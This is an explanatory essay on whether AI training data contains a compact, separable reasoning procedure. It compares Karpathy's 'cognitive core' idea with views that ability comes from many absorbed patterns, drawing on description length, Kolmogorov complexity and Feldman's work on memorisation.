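# Is there a compact learning algorithm hidden in AI training data?

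## What it would mean for data to contain an algorithm

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train them on very large collections of writing and code, and the resulting models can solve mathematics problems, write software, and pick up new tasks from a few examples in the request. Researchers disagree about where this general ability comes from. On the core view, human writing contains a compact procedure for reasoning and learning, which models acquire in training and engineers could separate from the many facts the models also store. On the many-patterns view, there is no such procedure, and the ability is the sum of very many facts, special-case rules and partial skills. On the learner view, a simple general algorithm does exist, but it is in the design of the learning system rather than in the text.

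People on all sides use the words "contain", "algorithm" and "compact" rather loosely, which makes the disagreement hard to judge. Most of what follows is an attempt to define these words, partly using the mathematics of data compression.

### Training, and where a model's knowledge sits

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. The model has no separate database of facts and no list of rules that a programmer could read.

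Training starts from random parameters. The network receives a stretch of text from the training corpus (the text, code and other data the developers have gathered) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats the process with more text. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Developers then refine the model by training it further on selected examples and rewarding good outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, calls this stage post-training.

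The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such model family, so the size of the training data can be compared with the size of the network. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining the larger one took about six weeks on up to 1,024 specialised chips and covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or some 170 per parameter. At two bytes each, its parameters fill about 64 gigabytes. The text, at roughly four characters per token, fills some 22 terabytes, and even very good compression would not shrink it to 64 gigabytes. The network therefore cannot contain a copy of the whole corpus. It stores whatever helps to predict many passages at once, plus some particular passages, and much of the dispute is about what the parameters contain.

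### Facts, rules of thumb and procedures

One example of a stored fact is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It answers one question, and nobody could work it out from related facts. An example of a heuristic, or rule of thumb, is that French nouns ending in *-tion* are feminine, which is true of a great many words but wrong for a few (*bastion* is masculine). Column addition with carrying is an algorithm for one task, a sequence of steps that gives the right answer for numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has added before.

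A learning procedure is more general than any of these because it takes examples of a new task and returns a way of doing it. Somebody who sees ten words of an invented language with their plurals, and then correctly forms the plural of an eleventh, has used a learning procedure. In strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says that an ordinary algorithm turns data into a result, whereas in machine learning "in goes the data and the desired result and out comes the algorithm".

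According to the core view, a model's parameters contain a second learning procedure after pretraining, one that, unlike pretraining, nobody wrote. The obvious candidate is in-context learning, a trained model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

These categories are harder to tell apart in practice than in the examples. A large enough set of heuristics can look like an algorithm over whatever range has been tested. Memorisation, the storage of particular training items, also looks like skill as long as the questions come from the training data. This is why people in this debate put so much weight on generalisation, meaning correct performance on cases outside the training data.

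### The addition table

Addition modulo 113 is clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. Take two numbers between 0 and 112, add them, and if the total reaches 113 or more, subtract 113; so 60 plus 70 gives 17. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Picking out one possibility among 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice), so the table written out in full comes to some 87,000 bits. This line of Python prints the same entries in order:

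`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

It has 58 characters. At 8 bits a character that makes 464 bits, less than a hundredth of the table.

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. It is named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, one of three people who arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. In symbols, K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }, where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the examples of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a trivial loop prints, and the digits of π, which look random but come from a short program. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are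 far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. If somebody filled the 12,769 cells by rolling a 113-sided die, the shortest description of the result would almost certainly be about as long as the table itself.

In this sense the addition table contains the rule for addition. The rule is not written anywhere in the table; it is the cheapest way of writing the table down. A textbook "contains" long division in a weaker sense, since a reader can copy the description out without being able to divide. And the rule does more than save space. Someone who has a third of the entries and works out the rule can fill in the other two thirds, while a bare list of the same entries is no help with the missing ones. (Small neural networks can also learn to complete this table from part of it, by a method that looks nothing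 like the line of code.)

Many partial descriptions lie between the raw list and the line of code, and a learner could get stuck at any of them. For example, a person who notices only that the order of the two numbers makes no difference can drop nearly half the table, which leaves 6,441 entries, or about 44,000 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That constant is negligible for terabytes of text, but for a procedure that is supposed to be tiny, it could be as large as the complexity being measured. In addition, no program can compute K(x) for every string x. Producing a short description proves that one exists, but failing to find one proves very little. A demonstration could therefore confirm the core view in its purest form, but no number of failed searches could refute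 it.

### Rule plus exceptions

Suppose 100 entries of the table contain copying errors, so the line of code no longer prints it exactly. The shortest description is now the rule plus a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits to identify the cell and another 6.8 to give the wrong value. The 100 exceptions add roughly 2,000 bits, for a total near 2,500, which is about 3% of the 87,000 bits needed to list the whole table. With this crude way of listing exceptions, the rule stops saving bits at around 4,200 of them, a third of the table.

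This is a two-part code, and it gives an exact meaning to the phrase "structure plus noise". Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out the standard formula:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

Here x is the data, H is a candidate model, L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down H, and the last term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once H is known. A regularity belongs in the model only if including it shortens the last term by more than it lengthens L(H). Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* uses the example of astronomical observations, where the model contains the laws of gravity and the settings for the case at hand, and the remaining bits describe the measurement error.

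Pretraining works on the second term. The penalty for each token is the logarithm of one over the probability that the network gave to the right answer, which is exactly the number of bits it would take to encode that token with the model's help. Training pushes the total down. It puts no comparable pressure on the first term. Engineers choose the number of parameters beforehand, and nothing in the usual objective directly favours a short rule over a long-winded one with the same predictions. (Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, counts the length of the model that makes the two terms together smallest, under a limit on computing time.)

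The first part of the code contains facts as well as reasoning. A large corpus repeats many times that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that stores this fact once saves bits at every repetition, so the fact belongs with the structure. In the astronomical example, too, the first part contains both the universal law and the particular settings. The core view therefore needs a further division inside the model, between a short law and a long list of particulars, and the two-part code does not guarantee that a clean division exists.

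### Two meanings of "distil", and Domingos's phrase

Vitányi writes that the main task of learning theory is to "distil the meaningful information present in the data". Distilling here means extracting the regularity from the data and leaving out the accidental details. People mean the same thing when they speak of distilling a reasoning procedure from text.

Engineers mostly use "distillation" in a narrower sense, to mean training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Google researchers, who noticed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A teacher might give a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. A student trained on all four numbers, rather than just the label "dog", also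 learns that dogs resemble cats more than cars. With language models, the student can train on text the teacher has written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned this way on as few as 1,000 examples. It also notes that the method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best models.

The student imitates whatever is in the teacher's outputs, including facts and heuristics. No step in the technique separates a procedure from the rest. A small student that performs well is therefore weak evidence for the core view until someone has checked what it failed to learn from the teacher.

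The phrase "master algorithm", also used in this connection, originally had a different meaning. Domingos's 2015 book for general readers, *The Master Algorithm*, describes five schools of machine learning, including neural networks, and conjectures that one universal learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. In Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), he compared it to the universal Turing machine, the theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. He described the Turing machine as a universal machine for deduction and the master algorithm as one for induction, which would take data and existing human knowledge as inputs. He did not expect to assemble it from the existing schools and thought it would need new ideas. Domingos's proposal therefore starts with the master algorithm and uses it to derive knowledge from data, which puts him much closer to the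 learner view than to the core view.

In *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the arguments for Domingos's conjecture relied on shifting senses of "data", "single", "universal", "learning" and "algorithm". For example, Domingos appealed to the uniform structure of the brain's cortex, yet was willing to consider a master algorithm that pooled the votes of several very different methods. A uniform cortex would, if anything, be evidence against that kind of algorithm. The meaning of "an algorithm hidden in text" can shift in the same way.

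### Three separate claims

Spelled out, the core view makes three claims:

1. The corpus contains a compact general procedure. Some short program for reasoning and learning would figure in any really economical description of the text.
2. Models that train on the corpus acquire this procedure, whatever heuristics they pick up besides.
3. Engineers can separate the procedure from everything else in the model and make the result small.

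A short description of the data may exist that no practical training method finds. A 2016 post on Computational Complexity, a blog on the theory of computation, made a version of this point against Domingos. It argued that a true master algorithm would have to find the smallest network of logic gates that fits the data, and that a method that could always do this would break modern cryptography. A reader replied that a learner only has to succeed on real-world data, not in the worst case. The reply seems right, but it leaves an empirical question of whether training finds the compact procedure in ordinary text, if there is one.

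A model might also have a general procedure that came from the network's design or from rewards in post-training rather than from the corpus. Or it could learn the procedure from text, but in a form that nobody can extract. For example, reasoning about a patient's symptoms draws on medical knowledge at nearly every step, so the procedure may be able to do little without that knowledge.

Finally, "small" needs a reference point. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) apply description length to skills instead of strings. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how short that program can be if it can use a trained model's weights without counting them toward its length. The true minimum can't be computed, so they searched for short programs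 that work on school mathematics, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Reaching full performance with weights that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude.

The kilobytes measure how little one has to add to a finished model to get a particular skill out of it. They don't include the model itself, which takes up gigabytes, so they don't show that the whole procedure is compact. How far the model could shrink is a separate measurement.

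## The view that a compact reasoning procedure can be separated from stored knowledge

The best-known version of the core view comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, Karpathy said that pretraining does two unrelated things, filling the network with knowledge and making it intelligent. He attributed the intelligence to "the algorithmic patterns in the internet". Training on these patterns, he said, forms small circuits in the network, sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation, which give it abilities such as in-context learning.

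Karpathy wants to remove most of a model's knowledge but keep its intelligence. He calls the result the cognitive core, a model that has strategies for solving problems and looks up facts as needed. He guessed that a very good one could have about a billion parameters (2 gigabytes at two bytes each), compared with roughly a trillion in the best models of the time.

### Why less knowledge might help

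Separating reasoning from stored knowledge is appealing partly because it could reduce computation. A conventional network uses all its parameters for every token it produces. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke asks why a model used to find the most important email in an inbox should also compute with parameters that store the order of the kings of England.

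Karpathy also suspects that the stored knowledge does harm. He considers it an advantage that people are bad at memorising, because someone who can't retain a page word for word has to look for the pattern in it. A language model, by contrast, can recite a random string after one or two training passes over it. Patel made a similar point about small children, who forget nearly everything from their first years but learn languages easily.

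Karpathy's own example was nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a simple chatbot. It runs on eight chips at once, and he had written his own routine to synchronize them. The coding assistants he tried kept suggesting the standard component instead. He concluded that they had memorized too much typical code. That may be right, but a model that reasoned badly would make the same mistake however little it had memorized. The example is also from 2025, and coding models have improved since then. In June 2026, programmer Simon Willison's weblog quoted Karpathy as saying of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". That remark doesn't retract his claim about memory, but if developers improved the coding models that much without removing knowledge, the knowledge can't have been the main obstacle.

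A better argument for moving facts from the parameters into the prompt is that a model stores far more data per token of its prompt than per token of its training text. Patel calculated that Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage per training token. While reading a prompt, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, some 35 million times as much. The comparison overstates the prompt's advantage, since most of those kilobytes are working space (a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits). Still, it fits what users see. Karpathy calls the knowledge in the parameters a "hazy recollection" and says that a model's answers about a book get much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

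### Altman's ideal model, and how small is small

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a similar machine as a long-term goal. In a public conversation recorded in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he told an audience member who asked about customising models that his ideal was "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". The user's conversations, books and emails would go into the prompt, and nobody would ever retrain the weights. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* quotes another version, in which the model also has superhuman reasoning, great speed and every tool imaginable. Altman added that it would hardly matter what the model itself knew, because it could find an answer by search or simulation.

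Altman didn't say how small "tiny" was, and he said that OpenAI could not build such a system yet. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a trillion tokens of context would need 320,000 terabytes of memory. A tiny model would need far less per token, but a trillion tokens is still nearly a fifth of the text used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Altman's design moves knowledge out of the weights, but the system as a whole still has an enormous amount of it.

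Patel thought that even a billion parameters was too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, was much better than the original GPT-4, which by his account had more than a trillion. If sizes kept falling like that, the core might need only tens of millions of parameters, or even millions. Karpathy replied that a billion already felt contrarian enough to him. His case for a floor rested partly on an intuition that a machine needs about a billion parameters to do anything interesting. He also argued that a model that has to look up everything can't think in its head, so it needs some basic curriculum of knowledge, though nothing esoteric. Patel's trend suggests that the early giant models used far more parameters than they needed, but it doesn't show where the shrinking will stop.

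More recently, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) expressed the same hope in *The secret of lightness*. He thinks it should be possible to fit a "programmatic reasoner" that matches today's best models into about 30 billion parameters. He raises the objection that the human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, but replies that language models aren't brains and that nobody knows what other network designs or training methods could do. That is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that such a model exists. His figure is thirty times Karpathy's, partly because he wants a more capable model. Karpathy only said that in 20 years one could have a very productive conversation with a billion-parameter model.

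### Why nobody can simply train one

Karpathy wrote in a July 2024 comment, which Willison (2024) reproduced, that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. For example, a worked chemistry problem shows how to set out a calculation and also gives the atomic weight of chlorine, and training rewards the network for predicting both.

His remedy is to have large models rewrite the data, with each generation preparing better text for the next until the training set is perfect. Trained on that set, even GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards, though it might be shaky on chemistry. He described much the same plan to Patel. He said that most pretraining text is garbage, such as stock tickers, and that models have to be big mainly to compress it all. He wants intelligent models to cut the text down to its cognitive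 part, and he thinks developers would then probably distil the small model from a much better large one. Some people who like the idea have suggested instead supplying the relevant facts alongside each training passage, so that the network gains little by storing them.

If Karpathy's plan succeeded, it would be good evidence that engineers can build a small reasoning model. It would be weaker evidence that ordinary text contains the reasoning procedure, because the small model would have learned from text that other models had rewritten, and those models might have gained some of their reasoning ability in post-training.

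### The older argument from prediction

In the interview, Karpathy more or less assumes that predicting text can make a network intelligent. Gwern's 2020 essay about OpenAI's model GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had already argued for this by working through what a network has to learn as its predictions improve.

A program that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits to encode each character. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, and knowing words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences a network produces begin to make sense. People predicting text reach about 0.7 bits. The remaining gains are small and hard to achieve. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, always choosing "she" instead of guessing between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead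 saves much less than that, as does knowing that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer. But a network can only improve further through gains like these, and it can't get all of them without modelling causes, motives and arguments, because the people who wrote the text were using them.

Gwern also gives a reason why an actual network, and not just an ideal predictor, would learn to reason instead of only memorising. The network memorises first because that is easy. He guesses that it could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise. As the number of examples grows, memorising them takes more space, and eventually a part of the network that really adds will predict better and take up less. Gwern expects the same thing to happen with whole tasks. When the text contains a huge number of slightly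 different tasks, learning how to pick up a task takes less space than learning every task separately.

Gwern writes as if training penalised bulky solutions, but the usual objective has no such penalty. Any pressure towards compactness must therefore come mostly from the limited number of parameters, and it is weaker in larger networks. That fits Karpathy's complaint that big models memorise too much, but it is hard to reconcile with Gwern's main claim that larger networks generalise better. Gwern suggests that a large network contains a vast number of small sub-models whose errors average out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions. He admits that researchers heavily debate all this. A network may need to be large to find a general method but could be much smaller once it has one.

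### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more mathematical argument in his 2023 talk "An Observation on Generalization". He wanted to explain why training a network on one task, such as predicting text, makes it better at another. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports on the talk, and the LessWrong post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* has a transcript.

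Let X be a large file of ordinary text, Y a file of examples from the task of interest, and C the length of a file after compression. For a good compressor,

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

because the compressor can use patterns in X to shorten Y. The difference between the two sides measures the structure that the files share. The best possible compressor would get the two files down to their joint Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. But a neural network is a kind of small computer, and Sutskever treats training as a search through the programs it can run. On this account, bigger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

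He looked for evidence in images because text models had a simpler explanation, which is that documents containing a repeating pattern usually continue it. In 2020 OpenAI had trained networks to predict the next pixel of a picture. The better they predicted, the better a simple classifier could recognise objects from their internal activity. The largest network nearly matched the best comparable methods on a standard test.

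The result supports the claim that prediction finds useful structure, but the structure that X and Y share in Sutskever's inequality can be of any kind. X helps when Y is a geography quiz because it mentions capital cities, and when Y is a set of equations because it contains algebra. The inequality holds in both cases, even though the capital cities and the algebra may have nothing in common. Compression can therefore explain why pretraining helps with so many tasks even if there is no general procedure.

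### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for a cognitive core goes roughly like this:

1. People reason when they write, so perfect prediction of their writing would require reproducing their reasoning.
2. Real networks, with enough text and computing power, get close enough to perfect prediction for reasoning to be worth learning.
3. A network is too small to memorise its whole corpus, so it does better with rules that cover many passages.
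4. The corpus contains so many different tasks that the best rules include procedures for reasoning and for learning new tasks.
5. These procedures reduce to one compact procedure.
6. That procedure can work on facts from outside the model, so engineers can remove most of the stored facts without damaging it.

In 2020 the doubtful step was the claim about real networks. Gwern himself said that the argument from perfect prediction had always felt to him like a magic trick. Training might have needed more text than exists, or networks might have gone on absorbing facts and surface detail without ever learning to reason. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that we can't infer from a result about the limit when models will get close to it. It also said that enthusiasts were relying entirely on the fact that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Models have since improved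 so far beyond GPT-3 that this doubt is now much weaker, though developers achieved part of that improvement through post-training rather than prediction.

The weakest step now is the one from many procedures to a single compact one. A good predictor of human writing needs some procedures, but they needn't have much to do with each other. Suppose the most economical description of a corpus includes 10,000 separate procedures, one for long division, another for working out who "she" refers to, and so on, each taking up 100 kilobytes. Together they would take up one gigabyte, which is very little next to the 22 terabytes of text used for Olmo 3, and the first four steps could all still be true. The procedures would also fit into Karpathy's billion parameters with space left over. So even if somebody built a capable billion-parameter model, it wouldn't show that the model contained a single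 general method.

Karpathy leaves open whether the reasoning procedure is a single algorithm. He talks about "all these little circuits and algorithms". In the same interview he said he wasn't sure that a single algorithm that could learn everything from the internet exists, although he was talking there about designing a learning system, not about the contents of a trained network. Gwern, comparing models with people, supposes that people learn a separate algorithm for each common kind of problem, memorise answers to very rare ones, and need flexible learning mainly for the problems in between.

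A defender of the core view can reply that the 10,000 procedures would share parts. Long division and checking an alibi both involve keeping track of intermediate results, and a compact description would include that part only once. This is plausible, but the argument from prediction doesn't establish how much the procedures share. They could share nearly everything or just a few routines.

The last step, removing the facts, has a similar problem. Goedecke points out that people learn ways of reasoning from concrete examples, and suggests that the technique may depend on those examples, so that a model without them would lose the technique too. He also mentions research at Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such abstractions, and they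 don't fit into a small network, a small core will reason badly however few facts it stores. Karpathy partly accepts the point about examples by leaving a basic curriculum of knowledge in the core. The size of the curriculum it needs is still in dispute, and researchers have begun to measure this by cutting memorised material out of trained models.

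## The view that ability is the sum of many absorbed patterns

On the many-patterns view, a smaller model has simply absorbed fewer of the patterns that make up ability. People who hold this view disagree about whether those patterns are stretches of text or small programs. A more radical position is that human intelligence is also a collection of narrow methods, in which case there may be no single general method to find.

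### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this view. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has seen, using statistics about which forms go together.

Their main argument is that when a model's output seems coherent, the reader is supplying the coherence. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. People who talk to each other also keep track of what the other person knows and intends, and a model never had a listener to share thoughts with. They also pointed out that models had passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. Researchers had shown this by altering the questions to remove the cues.

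The argument about meaning doesn't settle whether models contain a compact procedure. The one-line program for addition modulo 113 gets every entry right without any concept of number. A network could likewise have a short, general method for manipulating symbols without understanding anything in Bender and Gebru's sense.

The claim about stitching is more relevant. Taken literally, it describes older programs called n-gram models, which predict each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. Bender and Gebru acknowledge that newer models use much longer stretches of text and can seem coherent for paragraphs. Small neural networks can complete an addition table from part of its entries, which a program that only joined stored sequences couldn't do. The absorbed patterns must therefore include something more abstract than pieces of text.

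### A bank of small programs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, has proposed what that something might be. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) starts with word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and gave similar vectors to words that often occur together. Researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". The same shift worked for other nouns, so the system had in effect learned a small function for turning male words into female ones, although nobody had trained it to.

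Chollet thinks language models contain millions of much more complicated functions of this kind, which he calls vector programs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", some of the words select a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The programs form a continuous range, unlike the separate entries in an ordinary database. A slightly different prompt selects a slightly different program, and the model can use points between the ones it learned from. It can therefore produce much more than its developers put in, though not all of it will be accurate. Chollet says this is only a mental model, one of several useful ways to think about these systems.

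He drew a sharper conclusion in a 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. They discussed a school problem about a class of 30 students. A fifth of them are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, and the question is how many are some other age. Chollet said a model recognises the type of problem, fetches a stored template and fills in the numbers. Somebody who had never seen this type of problem would have to build a new program out of pieces they already had. Chollet thought that only building new programs counts as intelligence, and that language models just fetched old ones. He thought adding more templates would make a model more skilful but never generally intelligent, because there are infinitely many possible tasks.

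Patel replied that Google's Gemini 1.5 had translated into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. The training data did not include the language, so the model had no stored program for speaking it. If it instead retrieved a program for translating with the help of a grammar book, that program is already a learning procedure, at least for languages. If stored programs can be that general, Chollet's account no longer rules out the core view, and the remaining questions are how many such programs there are and how much they share.

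Chollet has since changed his mind about part of this. In January 2025, in a statement that Willison reproduced, he said that a system that passes his first test of novel puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, has something that "isn't pure memorized skill". A year later, in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credited reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, with "non-zero fluid intelligence". These models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. But Chollet and his colleagues think that a model's reasoning still depends on how well its training covered the subject, and that human reasoning has no such limit. They say the field needs new ideas, including methods for separating knowledge from reasoning, which Karpathy also wants.

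Their evidence is that reasoning models do best in fields such as competition mathematics and programming, where the corpus has plenty of material and a computer can check the answers. That pattern is real, but it has more than one explanation. Developers concentrate post-training on fields where they can check answers. Even a perfectly general reasoner would do badly in a field whose basic facts it had never learned, as a good mathematician would in contract law.

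Puzzles that need almost no knowledge avoid the second problem, which is why Chollet uses them in his tests. In spring 2026, he said that any rapid rise in scores on the newly released third version would be real progress, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But it may be hard to tell how much of a rise comes from practice on similar puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, it used their code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code.

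Chollet doesn't hold the many-patterns view about intelligence in general. According to Summify, a site that summarizes videos, he said in a 2026 interview that true general intelligence might fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Such summaries can be inaccurate, but Y Combinator, which published the interview, lists a chapter on that question. If the summary is right, Chollet thinks that a compact algorithm exists and that language models mostly don't have it.

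### Intelligence as a collection of narrow methods

Some people doubt that even humans have a general method. They point to evidence that the brain uses separate machinery for quite similar jobs. Some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can still recognise other objects, while people with a very rare condition can recognise faces but not other objects. Babies of six months can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A single general method for recognising things shouldn't work this unevenly. Skills also transfer poorly. Practising chess, for example, doesn't usually make someone better at unrelated things.

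There is also a mathematical argument, based on the "no free lunch" theorems. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well, including blind guessing, so a method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse on others. The usual reply is that real-world problems aren't a random selection from all possible problems. They have regularities, and a method can be general by exploiting them. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether the regularities in medicine, law and carpentry have enough in common for one method to handle them all.

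A better objection is that something has to produce the narrow methods. In people blind from birth, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille. This suggests the brain has a fairly general way of building specialised circuits for whatever it has to do. The finished brain could then be a huge collection of narrow methods even if the procedure that built it was short.

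The same could be true of language models, but they already have a short builder, the training program, which engineers wrote. Supporting the core view would require finding a second builder inside the trained network. Finding thousands of specialised circuits there wouldn't rule out a second builder, because a network could contain both.

### When good performance requires memorisation

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows mathematically that memorisation can be necessary, whereas Karpathy considers it a distraction from learning the general pattern. Feldman wanted to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including very unusual and mislabelled ones. He proved that the older theory, that a good learner should find the pattern and ignore the exceptions, is wrong when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case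 that are individually rare but together quite common.

For example, suppose a program learns to identify birds from 100,000 labelled photographs. Common kinds of picture make up 90% of all cases. The other 10% consists of 10,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. The chance that a particular rare kind appears exactly once in the training set is

100,000 × (1/100,000) × (1 − 1/100,000)^99,999 ≈ 0.37

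About 3,700 of the rare kinds appear once, about as many never appear, and the remaining 2,600 or so appear at least twice. The kinds that appear once will make up 3,700 × 1/100,000, or 3.7%, of future photographs. A learner that discards single examples as noise may get all of these wrong. The kinds that never appeared make up another 3.7%, and a learner without a rule for them can only guess. If those guesses are all wrong and everything else is right, the error rate is 3.7%. Also getting the kinds that appeared once wrong, by discarding their single examples, would double it to 7.4%.

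To benefit from memorising the useful examples, a learner has to memorise useless ones too. Some photographs are so odd that nothing like them will ever turn up again, so storing them doesn't help. But when the learner has seen only one example of a kind of picture, it can't tell whether that kind has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

Feldman's theorem, in its simplest form, is

error of the learner ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen training examples it gets wrong)

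where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the bird example τ₁ is 1/100,000, so the last term comes to 3.7% if the learner gets all 3,700 wrong. Feldman also works out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the single examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

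Experiments with images support this. Some privacy-preserving training methods limit the influence of any single example so strictly that the network can't memorise individual labels. In one comparison that Feldman cites, such training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the harder SVHN images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set. When they removed the training picture, the model's accuracy on the similar test picture fell sharply, while its accuracy on the other test pictures hardly changed.

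It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the theorem is about assigning labels. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, also warns that such results may not carry over to more typical datasets. But memorised examples may help with more than near-copies of themselves. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare things it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen.

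### What the core view can reply

Feldman's definition of memorisation gives the core view a good answer. He compares two training runs, one with a given example and one without it:

memorisation = P(right answer | trained with the example) − P(right answer | trained without it)

If this difference is large, say above 0.5, the learner has memorised the example. Someone who has worked out the rule for addition will get 60 + 70 right whether or not that entry was in the training data, so the difference is zero. Memorisation is necessary only where the other examples don't reveal the answer, as with the capital of Australia or the gender of *bastion*. A model can therefore need an enormous store of facts and exceptions and still contain a compact procedure, just as the addition table with copying errors can be described briefly by a rule and a list of the errors.

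Supporters of the core view can also say that the list needn't be inside the model. Feldman's learner has to answer from what it has stored, but a cognitive core could look up the 3,700 single examples in a file.

These replies work well for facts but less well for skills. Feldman mentions that an answer can be unpredictable only because finding the simple rule behind it takes too much computation. A network that can't find the rule does best to memorise cases that a cleverer learner could derive. The short description would exist, as the core view's first claim requires, but the network wouldn't have learned it.

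Goedecke also worries that the examples behind a technique may be "load-bearing". Looking up facts helps only if the model can still reason without storing them, and he suspects that reasoning could be "a complex relationship between many, many individual model weights".

This is possible, but needing examples to learn a technique is different from needing them to use it. A student may learn proof by contradiction from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, then forget that proof and keep the method. But a doctor who recognises a rare disease by recalling a similar patient still needs that memory. Reasoning probably involves both, and we can't tell from Goedecke's argument in what proportion.

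Lookup also works only if the model has learned enough to search for the right thing. It can find the most important email by reading the inbox. But if it hasn't learned that two drugs might interact, it may never search for the interaction. Karpathy's basic curriculum would have to include enough knowledge to prompt the right searches, which could be a lot.

Goedecke also worries that broad abstractions such as "animal" may need many parameters. If he is right, the core isn't small, but it could still be a single general procedure, so his worry doesn't support the many-patterns view.

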